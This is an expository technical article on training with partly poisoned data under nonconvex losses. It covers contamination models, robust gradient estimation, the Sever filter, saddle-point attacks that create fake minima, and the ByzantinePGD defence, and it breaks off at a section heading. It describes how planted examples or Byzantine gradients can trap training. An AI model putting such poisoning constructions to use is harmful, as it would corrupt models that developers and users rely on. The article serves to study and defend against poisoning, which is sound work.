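# What corruption-robust guarantees mean for nonconvex training objectives

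## Training on partly corrupted data when the loss is nonconvex

Training a machine learning model means choosing its parameters, a vector w of d numbers, so that a measure of error called the loss is small on average over a set of examples. Those examples often come from sources that nobody fully controls, such as web pages, user accounts or laboratory measurements with wrong labels. In data poisoning, an attacker inserts or alters training examples to damage the resulting model. Since the late 2010s, researchers in robust statistics (the study of estimation from data that contain outliers) have designed training methods that provably limit the harm a small fraction of arbitrary examples can do. When the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, the proofs bound how far the trained model falls short of the best possible one. Neural networks have nonconvex losses, with many valleys, ridges and flat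 spots. For these losses, the proofs usually give the weaker guarantee that the method finds a point where the loss on clean data is nearly flat.

### The loss, its derivatives and three averages

We write f_i(w) for the loss of example i at parameters w. In linear regression, example i is a pair (x_i, y_i) and f_i(w) = ½(w·x_i − y_i)², half the squared prediction error. The gradient ∇f_i(w) is the vector of d partial derivatives, one per parameter. It points in the direction of steepest increase, so gradient descent repeatedly takes small steps against the gradient averaged over examples. The Hessian ∇²f_i(w) is the d × d matrix of second derivatives. It describes curvature, and a negative eigenvalue means the loss curves downward along the corresponding eigenvector.

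A loss with a single parameter shows why both the slope and the second derivative matter. The function ½(w² − 1)² has slope 2w(w² − 1), which is zero at −1, 0 and 1. The loss has minima at −1 and 1 but a local maximum at 0. The second derivative distinguishes them because it is −2 at the maximum and 4 at each minimum.

Three different averages of the loss are in play, and a good deal of confusion comes from mixing them up:

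- The corrupted-sample objective is the average loss over the n examples that the training algorithm receives.
- The clean-sample objective is the average over the n examples as they stood before anyone tampered with them. The algorithm cannot compute it.
- The clean objective, F(w), is the average loss over the whole distribution that produced the clean examples.

Ordinary training minimises the corrupted-sample objective, while the guarantees concern F. The gap between the clean-sample objective and F is sampling error, which shrinks as n grows. The adversary creates the gap between the corrupted and clean samples, and without a defence nothing limits it. In *Sever*, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018) exploited this second gap to test their own training method, planting regression examples whose gradients at w = 0 cancel those of the clean examples. Ridge regression (linear regression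 with a penalty on large w) then returns w = 0, a model that predicts zero for every input. This point exactly minimises the corrupted-sample objective, but F can still have a large gradient there. Tuned versions of the attack succeeded once outliers made up roughly 2% of a synthetic dataset and 5% of a drug discovery dataset.

### What the adversary may do

Most of the theory assumes strong contamination. The algorithm specifies a sample size n, and n independent examples are drawn from the clean distribution. An adversary inspects all of them and replaces any fraction ε, below one half, with arbitrary points. The algorithm receives only the resulting sample. Current research still uses this definition. For example, *On the SoS Certifiability of Log-Concave Distributions* (2026) starts its treatment of outliers from it.

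*Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) compares the strong contamination model with weaker ones. Peter Huber's model, introduced in the 1960s, draws examples from a mixture (1 − ε)P + εN, where P is the clean distribution and N is noise that the adversary chooses without seeing the clean draws. This adversary can only add points. An intermediate model lets the adversary shift the distribution by up to ε in total variation distance, which allows both adding and removing points, but still without seeing the clean draws. A guarantee under strong contamination also holds under the weaker models, but the reverse is not true. In data poisoning, Huber's adversary is roughly like someone who can post pages for a web crawler to collect, while the strong adversary is like someone who can edit the finished dataset. The theorems in *Sever* cover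 the strong adversary, though its experiments only test attacks that add points.

Some assumption about the clean data is necessary, as an example from Diakonikolas and Kane shows. Suppose a distribution on the real line places probability ε on its mean, and no other value occurs twice. Without corruption, we can draw samples until a value repeats, and that value is the mean. But an adversary who can replace an ε fraction of the sample can remove every copy of that value, erasing all information about the mean.

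The usual assumption in training problems is a bound on the gradient spread σ. At every w, and along every unit vector v, the clean per-example gradients have standard deviation at most σ:

E[(v·(∇f(w) − ∇F(w)))²] ≤ σ².

The bound applies to one direction at a time. Summed over all d directions, the variance can be as large as dσ².

### Why the global minimum is too much to ask

No efficient algorithm can promise the global minimum of a general nonconvex loss, even on perfectly clean data, unless some famously hard problems turn out to be easy. Take a list of whole numbers a_1, …, a_d and the loss

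F(w) = Σ_j (w_j² − 1)² + (a·w)².

The loss reaches zero exactly when every w_j is +1 or −1 and those signs split the list into two groups with equal sums. Deciding whether such a split exists is a standard NP-complete problem, so an algorithm that always found the global minimum would solve it too. Li, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2024) note in *Robust Second-Order Nonconvex Optimization and Its Application to Low Rank Matrix Sensing* that global optimisation is intractable in general, even without corruption, so they aim for a locally optimal solution.

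Convex losses avoid this difficulty. If F is convex and the parameters range over a region of diameter D, then a point where the gradient has norm at most Δ has a loss within DΔ of the minimum. This bound can fail for nonconvex losses, as the flat peak at w = 0 showed, so the criterion has to be local. An approximate first-order stationary point has ‖∇F(w)‖ below a stated tolerance. An approximate second-order stationary point also has no Hessian eigenvalue below a small negative tolerance, which excludes peaks and clear saddle points.

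A typical guarantee then reads as follows. If an adversary replaces at most εn examples, and the clean gradients have spread at most σ at every w, then with high probability the algorithm returns a w with

‖∇F(w)‖ ≤ γ + Cσ√ε,

where C is a constant and more computation makes γ as small as desired. Any such statement has four parts, and a reader should look for each of them: the adversary (strong contamination), the assumptions on clean data (the bound σ), the criterion (a small gradient of F) and the error floor (Cσ√ε), which is the part of the error that more iterations cannot remove.

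With a finite sample, the floor also includes sampling error. *Optimal Rates for Robust Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Gao, Lowy and colleagues, 2024) splits the total into error due to corruption and statistical error that would be present even with clean data. More data reduces the statistical error but not the corruption error, as long as the adversary controls the same fraction of the sample.

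### From corrupted data to an inexact gradient

Most results in the area rest on a reduction to robust mean estimation, the problem of finding the mean of a distribution from a sample that contains outliers. At a fixed w, at most εn of the n gradients ∇f_1(w), …, ∇f_n(w) are arbitrary, and the others come from a distribution with mean ∇F(w) and spread at most σ. Recovering ∇F(w) from these gradients is therefore a robust mean estimation problem, regardless of the loss function and whether it is convex.

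Simple remedies do badly in high dimension. Vectors drawn from a d-dimensional Gaussian with unit variance in every direction lie about √d from their mean. An adversary who controls a fraction ε of the points can place them all at that distance in the same direction. No single point looks unusual, but together they shift the average by about ε√d. For d = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.01, the shift is 10, while the standard deviation in each direction is only 1. The coordinate-wise median can have an error of the same order.

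The efficient methods that Diakonikolas and Kane survey look for outliers that act together. To shift the average by δ along a unit vector v, an ε fraction of the points must lie on average about δ/ε away along v. Those points add about

ε · (δ/ε)² = δ²/ε

to the variance along v. Clean points have variance at most σ² there. So if the sample variance is at most a constant times σ² in every direction, δ²/ε is at most of order σ², which means that δ is at most of order σ√ε. The largest eigenvalue of the sample covariance matrix checks all directions at once. When it is too large, its eigenvector shows the direction in which the outliers have lined up. The algorithm removes or down-weights the points with extreme projections along that direction and repeats the check. It loses some clean points along the way, but the rule makes it remove more outliers than clean points on average.

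The adversary can also delete clean points, but this does no more harm. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, any εn clean points together contribute at most about σ√ε to the deviation of the average along a given direction.

The resulting estimator runs in polynomial time and has error of order σ√ε, with no factor of d. With σ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the error is of order 0.1, compared with 10 for the naive average in the million-dimensional example. Because the error scales with the square root of ε, cutting the corruption a hundredfold, to one example in ten thousand, reduces the error only tenfold. No estimator can improve on this order when bounded spread is the only assumption.

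In practice, the rate's usefulness depends on the amount of data and on σ. For σ = 1, *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia, 2020) gives the error as √ε + √(d/n) up to constants, so the sampling term falls to the level of the corruption term only when n reaches about d/ε. A model with a million parameters and 1% corruption would need about a hundred million examples to reach that point. The spread σ may also grow with the size of the model. Li and colleagues say that their error bounds are independent of the dimension only if the spread is too.

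The error can be smaller when the data have light tails. For log-concave distributions, which include the Gaussian, *On the SoS Certifiability of Log-Concave Distributions* gives an error of order m·ε^(1−1/m), where m is the order of the moments the method uses. For m above 2, this is smaller than √ε once ε is small enough. Per-example gradients of a neural network may well have heavier tails, and work on robust training mostly assumes only bounded spread.

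With this estimator in hand, the optimisation can proceed without further reference to the data. The training algorithm has access to a Δ-inexact gradient oracle, a procedure that takes any w and returns a vector g with

‖g − ∇F(w)‖ ≤ Δ, where Δ is of order σ√ε.

The adversary may choose the error, and the error can point the same way at every step, so it may not average out over many steps as the noise in ordinary stochastic gradient descent does. The same oracle also describes distributed training in which some machines, called Byzantine workers, send arbitrary gradients.

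An inexact gradient is useful only if the gradient at w is informative about nearby points, and smoothness supplies this. F is β-smooth if

‖∇F(w) − ∇F(w′)‖ ≤ β‖w − w′‖ for all w and w′,

so that the slope cannot change abruptly over a short step. Smoothness of the average is a milder demand than smoothness of every example's loss. Gao and colleagues illustrate this with f_x(w) = −½x‖w‖², where x is a Gaussian random number. Since x can be arbitrarily large, no single β works for all examples, yet their average is a smooth function.

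### One bound for every w at once

The argument so far has a gap, because the high-probability error bound for mean estimation requires w to be fixed before the data are drawn. Gradient descent meets this condition only at its starting point, since each later w depends on gradients of the same examples. Li and colleagues point out that the gradients at later iterates therefore no longer count as independent draws. The adversary worsens the problem, because the planted examples can steer the iterates towards parameters at which the clean sample happens to represent F badly.

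The standard fix is to prove the bound for all w in a region simultaneously. The proof covers the region with a finite net of points, so that every w is close to one of them, and shows that the estimate is accurate at all the net points. The number of net points grows exponentially with d, but the chance of failure at any one of them falls exponentially with n, so a sample size proportional to d (with logarithmic factors) can be enough. Smoothness then extends the bound to the rest of the region. Gao and colleagues build the net into the algorithm, which estimates the gradient at the net point nearest to the current w. With a spacing of σ√ε/β, using the net point instead of w adds at most β · σ√ε/β = σ√ε to the error, the same order as before. Their final theorems are for convex F, but this step does not use convexity.

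How one sets up the uniform bound has a large effect on the data requirement. The main analysis in *Sever* needs a single set of well-behaved examples that serves for every w. Gao and colleagues found a mistake in the sample size that Diakonikolas and colleagues had derived for this condition. The corrected figure is of order

dL²/(εσ²) + dL⁴/σ⁴,

where L bounds how far any single clean gradient can lie from ∇F(w). If the clean gradients vary equally in all d directions, L is at least σ√d, and the requirement grows to d²/ε + d³. For a million parameters the second term alone is 10^18 examples. Allowing the set of well-behaved examples to change with w brings the requirement back to about d/ε.

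The theorem of Li and colleagues for nonconvex losses assumes that every iterate stays inside a bounded region, because a finite net cannot cover an unbounded one. Anyone applying the theorem has to check this assumption separately for each problem.

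## The basic promise: a small gradient on the clean objective

The guarantee with the fewest assumptions is that training ends at an approximate first-order stationary point of the clean objective. For a tolerance τ, this is a point w with

‖∇F(w)‖ ≤ τ.

If the clean loss F is β-smooth and its gradient at a point has norm at most τ, moving a distance s from that point lowers F by at most τs + βs²/2, so no short move lowers it much. The gradient is this small at minima, but also at maxima, saddle points and points on gentle slopes.

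Many proofs confine w to a closed region H. The best point in H may then lie on the boundary, where the gradient need not be small, so Diakonikolas and colleagues use a one-sided condition. A point w in H is a γ-approximate critical point of f if

v·∇f(w) ≥ −γ

for every unit vector v along which a sufficiently short step from w stays in H. In other words, no available direction lowers f at a rate faster than γ. In the interior of H every direction is available, including the one opposite to the gradient, and the condition becomes ‖∇f(w)‖ ≤ γ. On the boundary it can be much weaker. Take f(w) = w² on the interval from 2 to 3. The point w = 2 is critical with γ = 0 although the slope there is 4, because the only available direction leads uphill. A solution on the boundary may therefore reflect the choice of H more than the shape of the loss, and anyone relying on the guarantee should check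 for this.

### Descent with an inexact gradient

The simplest way to reach a stationary point is to run gradient descent with the Δ-inexact oracle. Let g be the oracle's answer at w, and take the step w⁺ = w − g/β. Smoothness gives

F(w⁺) ≤ F(w) + ∇F(w)·(w⁺ − w) + (β/2)‖w⁺ − w‖².

After substituting the step, the last two terms equal (‖g‖² − 2∇F(w)·g)/(2β). Completing the square turns the bracket into ‖g − ∇F(w)‖² − ‖∇F(w)‖², and the first of these terms is at most Δ². Hence

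F(w⁺) ≤ F(w) − (‖∇F(w)‖² − Δ²)/(2β).

As long as the clean gradient is longer than Δ, every step lowers the clean loss, whichever direction the adversary picks for the error. Once the gradient is shorter than Δ, the inequality allows the loss to rise by up to Δ²/(2β) per step, and the iterates may stall or drift.

The same inequality bounds the number of steps needed. If G is the gap between F at the starting point and the minimum of F, the total decrease over T steps cannot exceed G, so the average of ‖∇F‖² over the iterates is at most Δ² + 2βG/T. After T = 2βG/Δ² steps, at least one iterate has a clean gradient with norm at most √2·Δ. The algorithm cannot identify that iterate because it does not have access to ∇F, but it can return the iterate with the smallest ‖g‖, where the clean gradient has norm at most (2 + √2)Δ, or about 3.4Δ.

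With β = G = 1, this takes 200 steps when Δ = 0.1 and 20,000 when Δ = 0.01. A hundredfold cut in corruption thus lowers the error floor tenfold but raises the number of steps needed to reach it a hundredfold.

Neural network training usually estimates each gradient from a small random batch, which adds noise. *Learning Deep Neural Networks under Agnostic Corrupted Supervision* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2021) includes a theorem for an oracle whose error is the sum of a bias of length at most Δ and random noise with mean zero and variance s². A smaller step size averages out the noise, and the gradient again falls to order Δ, now after about 1/Δ² + s²/Δ⁴ steps. Further steps do not improve the bound. Liu and colleagues present this as a standard fact about optimisation with biased gradients, and it does not require convexity.

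### A hilltop that meets the guarantee

Even with one parameter, a point can satisfy this guarantee and still have a high loss. Let F(w) = (w² − 1)²/4, which is half the earlier example with minima at −1 and 1. The local maximum at w = 0 now has height 0.25, and the slope is w³ − w. With Δ = 0.1, the oracle may return 0 wherever the slope lies between −0.1 and 0.1. This includes an interval around each minimum, where the loss is below 0.003, and a third interval from about −0.101 to 0.101, where the loss is about 0.245 or more. If descent starts in the third interval and the oracle returns 0, it never moves. Its output satisfies ‖∇F(w)‖ ≤ Δ, as the theorem requires, but the loss there is more than eighty times the highest loss in the intervals around the minima.

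With exact gradients, only w = 0 would trap descent. Corruption widens that point into an interval, and a starting point drawn uniformly between −1.5 and 1.5 has about a 7% chance of falling in it. From anywhere else in that range, the slope is large enough for descent to get near a minimum despite the adversary.

Planted data can produce this oracle. Suppose that the clean gradients have spread σ = 1 and that the adversary controls 1% of the sample. Under the theory, the adversary can plant any loss functions, so suppose each planted function has gradient 99(w − w³) for |w| ≤ 0.1. The clean 99% of the sample contributes 0.99(w³ − w) to the average gradient, up to sampling error, and the planted 1% cancels this by contributing 0.99(w − w³). At w = 0.1 each planted gradient is about 9.8, and together they raise the variance of the gradients from 1 to just under 2. A filter has to tolerate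 variance up to some constant multiple of σ², and if that multiple is 2 or more, it removes none of the planted functions.

### Sever: train first, inspect afterwards

Descent with a robust oracle has to run robust mean estimation on the whole dataset at every step. Sever, the algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues, does this only after ordinary training has finished:

1. Run a standard training algorithm on the current set of examples S until it reaches a γ-approximate critical point w of the average loss over S.
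2. Compute the gradient of every example at w, subtract the average, and find the direction v along which the centred gradients vary most. The score of an example is the square of its centred gradient's projection on v.
3. If the average score is below a constant times σ², return w. Otherwise draw a threshold uniformly between 0 and the largest score, remove every example whose score reaches the threshold, and go back to step 1.

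The random threshold makes an example's chance of removal proportional to its score. When the average score is too high, the outliers in S account for at least half of the total score, so a round removes at least as many outliers as clean examples on average. The number of outliers still in S plus the number of clean examples removed starts at no more than εn and does not grow on average, so with probability at least 9/10 it never exceeds 10εn. When this holds, Sever discards at most 11εn examples.

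In each round, Sever either removes examples or stops because the average score is low enough. When it stops, the gradients at w have small variance in every direction, so the remaining outliers can shift the average gradient by at most order σ√ε, by the variance argument for robust mean estimation. Training has already made the average gradient over S small, so the clean gradient at w must be small too.

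The formal result, Theorem 2.1 in *Sever*, concerns loss functions bounded below on a closed region H. It assumes a set of at least (1 − ε)n good examples with two properties:

- At every w in H, the covariance matrix of the good examples' gradients has no eigenvalue above σ².
- At every w in H, the average gradient of the good examples lies within σ√ε of ∇F(w).

Under these conditions Sever returns, with probability at least 9/10, a (γ + O(σ√ε))-approximate critical point of F. The constant in the O does not depend on the dimension. The first condition limits how far outliers can shift the average without raising the variance enough to be detected, and the second keeps sampling error below the error floor.

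Diakonikolas and colleagues also analyse the version that filters at every step, and neither method is better in every respect. Sever needs a stronger condition on the data, because one good set must work for every w. Its training algorithm must also find near-critical points of the corrupted average, and the planted functions may have made that average rough even where F is smooth. In practice, though, Sever often needed only a few training runs, and each run can use fast existing software.

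The experiments with Sever used ridge regression and support vector machines (linear classifiers trained with a piecewise linear loss), which both have convex losses. On a drug discovery dataset with 10% outliers, Sever's mean squared test error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for other defences and 1.23 on uncorrupted data. On a spam dataset with 1% outliers, Sever misclassified at most 7.34% of test emails, compared with 13.43% to 20.48% for the other defences.

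The experimental code removed a fixed share of the highest-scoring examples in each of a fixed number of rounds, without the stopping test that the theorem's certificate depends on. With 3% outliers in the spam data, the error was as high as 13.53% after two rounds. The first model classified some planted emails correctly, so their gradients were zero and the filter could not detect them until the removal of other outliers had changed the model. A third round reduced the error on the difficult attacks to 7.4% or less.

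### What convexity adds

Corollary 2.3 in *Sever* converts a small gradient into a bound on the loss when H is convex and has radius r. If F is convex, the output's loss exceeds the minimum by at most order (σ√ε + γ)r. If F is also ξ-strongly convex, meaning its curvature is at least ξ in every direction, the excess is at most order (εσ² + γ²)/ξ.

The proof follows F along the straight line from the output w to the minimiser w*. If w is a δ-approximate critical point, the slope along this line starts at −δ or higher. Because F is convex, the slope never decreases, so it stays at or above −δ and F falls by at most δ times the length of the line. Under ξ-strong convexity, the slope rises by at least ξ per unit of length. Since the slope is at most 0 at w*, the line is no longer than δ/ξ, and the excess loss is at most δ²/ξ.

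This argument requires the slope to keep increasing, which it doesn't do in the two-minimum example. From w = 0.1 to the minimum at w = 1, the slope starts at −0.099 and falls to −0.385 near w = 0.58 before rising to 0. The convex bound would limit the excess loss at w = 0.1 to 0.099 × 0.9, or about 0.09, but the actual excess is 0.245. At w = 0, the top of the hill, the slope is zero, so the bound would be zero too. Multiplying F by a large enough constant makes the hill arbitrarily high while the slope at its top stays zero, so the gradient norm alone cannot bound the excess loss of a general nonconvex function.

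Strong convexity also improves the descent itself. Prasad, Suggala and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation*, developed robust gradient descent independently of Sever, for losses that are ξ-strongly convex and β-smooth. Their data come from Huber's weaker contamination model. They let the oracle's error grow with distance from the optimum, up to a‖w − w*‖ + b. With step size 2/(β + ξ), the iterates satisfy

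‖w_t − w*‖ ≤ κᵗ‖w_0 − w*‖ + b/(1 − κ), where κ = (β − ξ + 2a)/(β + ξ).

If a < ξ, then κ is below 1 and the first term shrinks geometrically. The number of steps is therefore logarithmic in the desired accuracy, whereas the nonconvex argument needs order 1/Δ² steps. The bound also controls both the gradient and the distance to the best parameters. With unlimited data and bounded fourth moments, the paper's gradient estimator has an error of order √(ε log d), slightly worse than Sever's √ε.

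Such a contraction is impossible when F has two separate minima, because descent started at one would have to move to the other. The proof by Prasad and colleagues also uses a fresh batch of examples at every step, so that w is fixed before the algorithm uses the batch. A logarithmic number of steps requires few batches, but 1/Δ² steps require many. Under strong contamination, fresh batches do not even make w independent of later batches, because the adversary has seen every batch in advance and can still steer w through the outliers in early ones.

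Convexity is a remedy for the limits of local search, since the inexact gradients themselves may contain enough information to rule out a bad solution. Suppose that F̃ is a function whose gradient lies within Δ of ∇F everywhere on a convex region of diameter D. The difference F̃ − F then changes by at most DΔ between any two points. If w̃ is a global minimiser of F̃, it follows that

F(w̃) − F(w*) ≤ F̃(w̃) − F̃(w*) + DΔ ≤ DΔ,

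and this step does not assume that either function is convex. *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (2019) contains a lemma along these lines, which uses gradient estimates that are accurate at all parameters to control the excess loss of a minimiser. In the two-minimum example, any F̃ whose slope stays within 0.1 of the true slope is still at least 0.14 higher on the hilltop than at the nearer minimum. A global minimiser of F̃ would therefore lie close to −1 or 1 and have a clean loss below 0.003. Gradient descent misses this because it never compares distant points, and finding global minima is intractable in general.

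### Tests on neural networks

Sever applies in principle to any differentiable loss, but the memory and computation it needs grow with both the number of examples and the number of parameters. Liu and colleagues point out that using it in their experiments would require the gradients of 60,000 examples for a network with millions of parameters. With one million parameters and four bytes per number, storing those gradients would take 240 gigabytes. An algorithm can find the leading direction of the gradient matrix without storing all of it, but it then has to pass over the data repeatedly.

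Liu and colleagues reduce the computation by assuming that the adversary can corrupt only the labels. By the chain rule, an example's gradient is the product of the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's outputs and the derivative of those outputs with respect to the parameters. A false label changes only the first factor, which has one entry per output. Their method computes the length of this factor for each example in a batch, drops the ε fraction of examples with the largest values, and averages the gradients of the rest.

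Suppose that the first factor has length at most k on clean examples and that the second never stretches a vector by more than a factor of C. Any false label that survives the filter also has a first factor no longer than k, because otherwise every dropped example would exceed k too, and more than an ε fraction of the batch would have false labels. The lemma of Liu and colleagues then bounds the error of the average gradient by 4Ckε. This bound is proportional to ε rather than √ε, but it requires a bound on every example, whereas Sever assumes one only on the variance. The final guarantee on the clean gradient is of order ε√q, where q is the number of outputs.

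A three-layer network was trained to locate facial features in photographs from the CelebA dataset. When 40% of the training targets came from a false linear rule, ordinary training gave an R² of −32 on clean test data, far worse than always predicting the mean. The robust method reached 0.85, out of a maximum of 1. A nine-layer convolutional network was trained to classify small images from CIFAR-10, with 45% of the training labels changed to another class. Its test accuracy was 48% with ordinary training and 71% with the robust method.

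These results show that limiting the influence of individual gradients can help a real network, but they are weak evidence for the theorem. The experiments measured test accuracy and R², while the theorem bounds the norm of the clean gradient. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the link between a smaller gradient and better generalisation is a hypothesis. The corruption rates were also too high for the bound to be informative. No clean example's gradient can be longer than Ck, so neither can their average, and an error bound of 4Ckε is no tighter than this limit once ε reaches 25%. The network's success at 45% must have other causes. One may be that the experimenters used fixed patterns of false labels rather than tailoring them to the defence.

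Setting the filter also requires an estimate of ε. In the 45% experiment, a variant that trains two networks together reached 74% accuracy when given the true rate. Its accuracy was 65% with an assumed rate ten percentage points too low, and 79% with one ten points too high.

### The spread has to stay bounded everywhere

The error floor σ√ε is proportional to σ, and the theorem needs one σ that holds at every w in H. Some models, such as logistic regression and support vector machines, satisfy this easily. Their gradient on each example is the input vector multiplied by a number between −1 and 1, so a bound on the spread of the inputs bounds the spread of the gradients for all w.

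Linear regression already fails the condition on an unbounded region. With the loss (y − w·x)², Diakonikolas and colleagues bound the variance of the gradient along any direction by

4s²ν + 4Cs⁴‖w − w*‖²,

where ν is the variance of the label noise, s² bounds the second moment of the inputs in any direction and C is a constant that controls their fourth moments. Far from w*, the spread therefore grows in proportion to the distance. A more general version of their theorem accommodates this by replacing σ with σ_0 + σ_1‖w − w*‖, which makes the error floor depend on where the algorithm stops.

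For strongly convex losses, this dependence matters little if the curvature is large enough compared with σ_1√ε. A small gradient then bounds the distance to w*, so the algorithm can restart on a smaller region with a smaller σ. Repeating this a logarithmic number of times removes σ_1 and the original radius from the final bound. This does not work for a general nonconvex loss, because a small gradient does not bound the distance to w*.

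Networks with several layers can behave much worse, because their weights multiply one another. Consider a network with a single weight in each of two layers, which predicts uvx from an input x. Let the true label be x plus noise, with x and the noise both standard Gaussian, and let the loss be half the squared error. The largest spread of the gradient in any direction is

√(u² + v²) · √(2(uv − 1)² + 1).

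At the good solution u = v = 1, this is about 1.4. Over the region where both weights lie between −10 and 10, it reaches about 2,000. With 1% corruption and the constant in the error floor set to 1, the floor is 0.14 if σ takes its value at the solution and about 200 if σ must hold over the whole region. The weights u = v = 5 have a clean gradient of length 170, so they satisfy the guarantee with the floor of 200, even though the network predicts 25x where the right answer is close to x.

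This difficulty remains under weaker assumptions about the tails of the data. *Empirical Risk Minimization for Losses without Variance* (2023) analyses robust gradient descent for heavy-tailed losses whose gradients may have infinite variance. Its method requires only a lower-order moment of each gradient coordinate to be finite, but the same bound on that moment must still hold for every parameter vector under consideration.

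Sever also takes σ as an input. If the user sets it too low, the filter may keep removing clean examples, and if it is too high, the filter tolerates more harmful outliers. The right value depends on how much the clean gradients vary in the direction where they vary most, but the user cannot separate the clean gradients from the planted ones. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that real data often have a few directions of large variation and many of small variation, and that the few large ones then set the error floor for the rest.

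## The stronger promise: escaping saddle points despite corruption

A small clean gradient does not rule out a saddle point, where the loss curves upward in some directions and downward in others. The two-weight network that predicts uvx has one at u = v = 0. Its clean loss is

F(u, v) = ½(uv − 1)² + ½,

and the gradient at the origin is zero. Moving the weights in opposite directions from there raises the loss, while increasing both or decreasing both lowers it. At the saddle the network predicts zero for every input and has a loss of 1, compared with 0.5 at the best weights.

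A second-order guarantee excludes such points by adding a condition on curvature. A point w is an (ε_g, ε_H)-second-order stationary point if

‖∇F(w)‖ ≤ ε_g and λ_min(∇²F(w)) ≥ −ε_H,

where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue. At the origin, the Hessian of the network's loss has eigenvalues 1 and −1, so any ε_H below 1 excludes the saddle. The condition also removes the hilltop in the one-parameter example with minima at −1 and 1. Throughout the interval around 0 where the slope is at most 0.1, the second derivative is below −0.9. Tolerances of 0.1 for the gradient and 0.5 for the curvature therefore leave only points near the two minima.

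Work on this guarantee usually assumes that saddle points are strict, meaning that the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue there. This rules out cases like w³ at w = 0, where the slope and second derivative are both zero. That point counts as second-order stationary even with zero tolerances, although the loss falls to the left. If the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue at every stationary point other than a local minimum, a second-order stationary point with zero tolerances is a local minimum. With positive tolerances, a saddle still qualifies as second-order stationary if its downward curvature is weaker than ε_H.

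The proofs also need the curvature to change gradually. F has a ρ-Lipschitz Hessian if

‖∇²F(w) − ∇²F(w′)‖ ≤ ρ‖w − w′‖ for all w and w′.

Suppose the Hessian at w has an eigenvalue of −γ. At least one of the two directions along the corresponding eigenvector does not lead uphill at first. Moving a distance s in that direction lowers F by at least γs²/2 − ρs³/6, which equals 2γ³/(3ρ²) when s = 2γ/ρ. With ρ = 1, the guaranteed decrease is 0.67 for γ = 1 but less than 0.001 for γ = 0.1.

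### How an adversary creates a fake minimum

With exact gradients, a small random push is enough to leave a strict saddle. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, show with a two-parameter example why this fails under attack. Near the origin, let

F(w) = w₁²/2 − λw₂²/2, with λ > 0.

The two-weight network has this shape near its saddle, with λ = 1, if we rotate the axes and ignore a constant and higher-order terms.

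The gradient is (w₁, −λw₂), so a descent step of size η multiplies w₁ by 1 − η and w₂ by 1 + ηλ. Descent that starts on the line w₂ = 0 converges to the saddle. A random push moves the starting point off that line with probability 1, and w₂ then grows geometrically. With η = 1 and λ = 0.1, w₂ grows from 0.001 to 1 in 73 steps.

A Δ-inexact oracle can stop this growth. Wherever |w₂| ≤ Δ/λ, the second component of the gradient is no longer than Δ, so the oracle may return (w₁, 0). Descent then shrinks w₁ and leaves w₂ unchanged, and the oracle can do the same at every later step. It can even add Δ to the second component, with the sign that pushes w₂ back towards zero. In the strip |w₂| < Δ/λ, the returned vectors are then the gradients of

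w₁²/2 + Δ|w₂| − λw₂²/2,

which has a local minimum at the origin. Yin and colleagues call this a fake local minimum, and they call the strategy a saddle point attack.

Suppose that the algorithm draws its starting point uniformly from a disc of radius r around the saddle. If r ≤ Δ/λ, the whole disc lies in the strip and the adversary can always trap descent. For a larger disc, the probability of being stuck is

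(2/π)(arcsin q + q√(1 − q²)), where q = Δ/(λr).

With Δ = 0.01 and λ = 0.1, the strip extends 0.1 to either side of the line w₂ = 0. A point drawn from the disc lands in the strip with probability 100% if the disc's radius is 0.1, 61% if it is 0.2 and 13% if it is 1. Drawing from the rim of the largest disc instead lowers the probability to 6%, but not to zero, because the strip still crosses the rim.

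Perturbations designed for exact gradients are far too small for this. In the exact-gradient version of Yin and colleagues' algorithm, the perturbation radius equals the gradient tolerance. If that tolerance is Δ and λ is at most 1, the disc stays within the strip.

Saddle points are harder to escape in high dimensions. A random point in a d-dimensional ball of radius r typically lies only about r/√d from the centre along any one direction. With a million parameters, the ball has to be about a thousand times wider than the strip for a random point to have a good chance of landing outside the strip. But a perturbation that large can raise the loss, because most of it may point in directions that curve upward.

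### ByzantinePGD

The defence of Yin and colleagues, ByzantinePGD, is a form of perturbed gradient descent (PGD). They designed it for a master machine that combines gradients from many workers, some of them Byzantine, but it works with any Δ-inexact gradient oracle. The adversary may know the algorithm, all the data and every past iterate. It only lacks the ability to predict the master's random numbers. The algorithm runs as follows:

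1. Take descent steps w − g/β, where g is the oracle's answer and β is the smoothness constant of F, until ‖g‖ is at most 3Δ. Call the resulting point w̃.
2. Draw a random point from the ball of radius r around w̃, and run up to T descent steps from there.
3. If the iterate gets a distance R away from the drawn point, treat w̃ as a saddle and resume ordinary descent from the new position. Otherwise, go back to w̃ and repeat step 2 with a new random point.
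4. If Q rounds pass without a move of length R, return w̃.

Earlier methods for clean data recognised an escape by a drop in the loss. Under corruption, this test would need a robust estimate of the loss as well as the gradient, whereas the algorithm always knows how far its parameters have moved. Distance also guarantees progress. An inexact step of length s lowers F by at least βs²/4 − Δ²/β, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a move of length R within T steps lowers F by at least

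βR²/(4T) − Δ²T/β.

With the right choice of R and T, this decrease exceeds any increase caused by the perturbation. An adversary could move the iterate away from a good point to make it look like an escape, but only if the clean loss falls.

Several rounds are necessary because a single random point may land where the adversary can keep it from escaping the saddle. If the saddle's downward curvature is strong enough, each round succeeds with probability at least ½ whatever the adversary does, so the chance that seven rounds all fail is below 1%.

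Theorem 3 of Yin and colleagues assumes that F is β-smooth with a ρ-Lipschitz Hessian and that Δ ≤ 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the output satisfies

‖∇F(w̃)‖ ≤ 4Δ and

λ_min(∇²F(w̃)) ≥ −1900(√ρ + β) · Δ^(2/5)d^(1/5) · log(10/Δ).

The algorithm takes at most 2βGQ/(3Δ²) steps, where G is the gap between the starting loss and the minimum. Q grows only logarithmically with 1/δ and 1/Δ, so the number of steps is of order 1/Δ² up to logarithmic factors, the same as for reaching a small gradient alone. The iterates stay within a distance of order G/Δ from the starting point, so the oracle only has to be accurate within that distance.

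### Where the exponent 2/5 comes from

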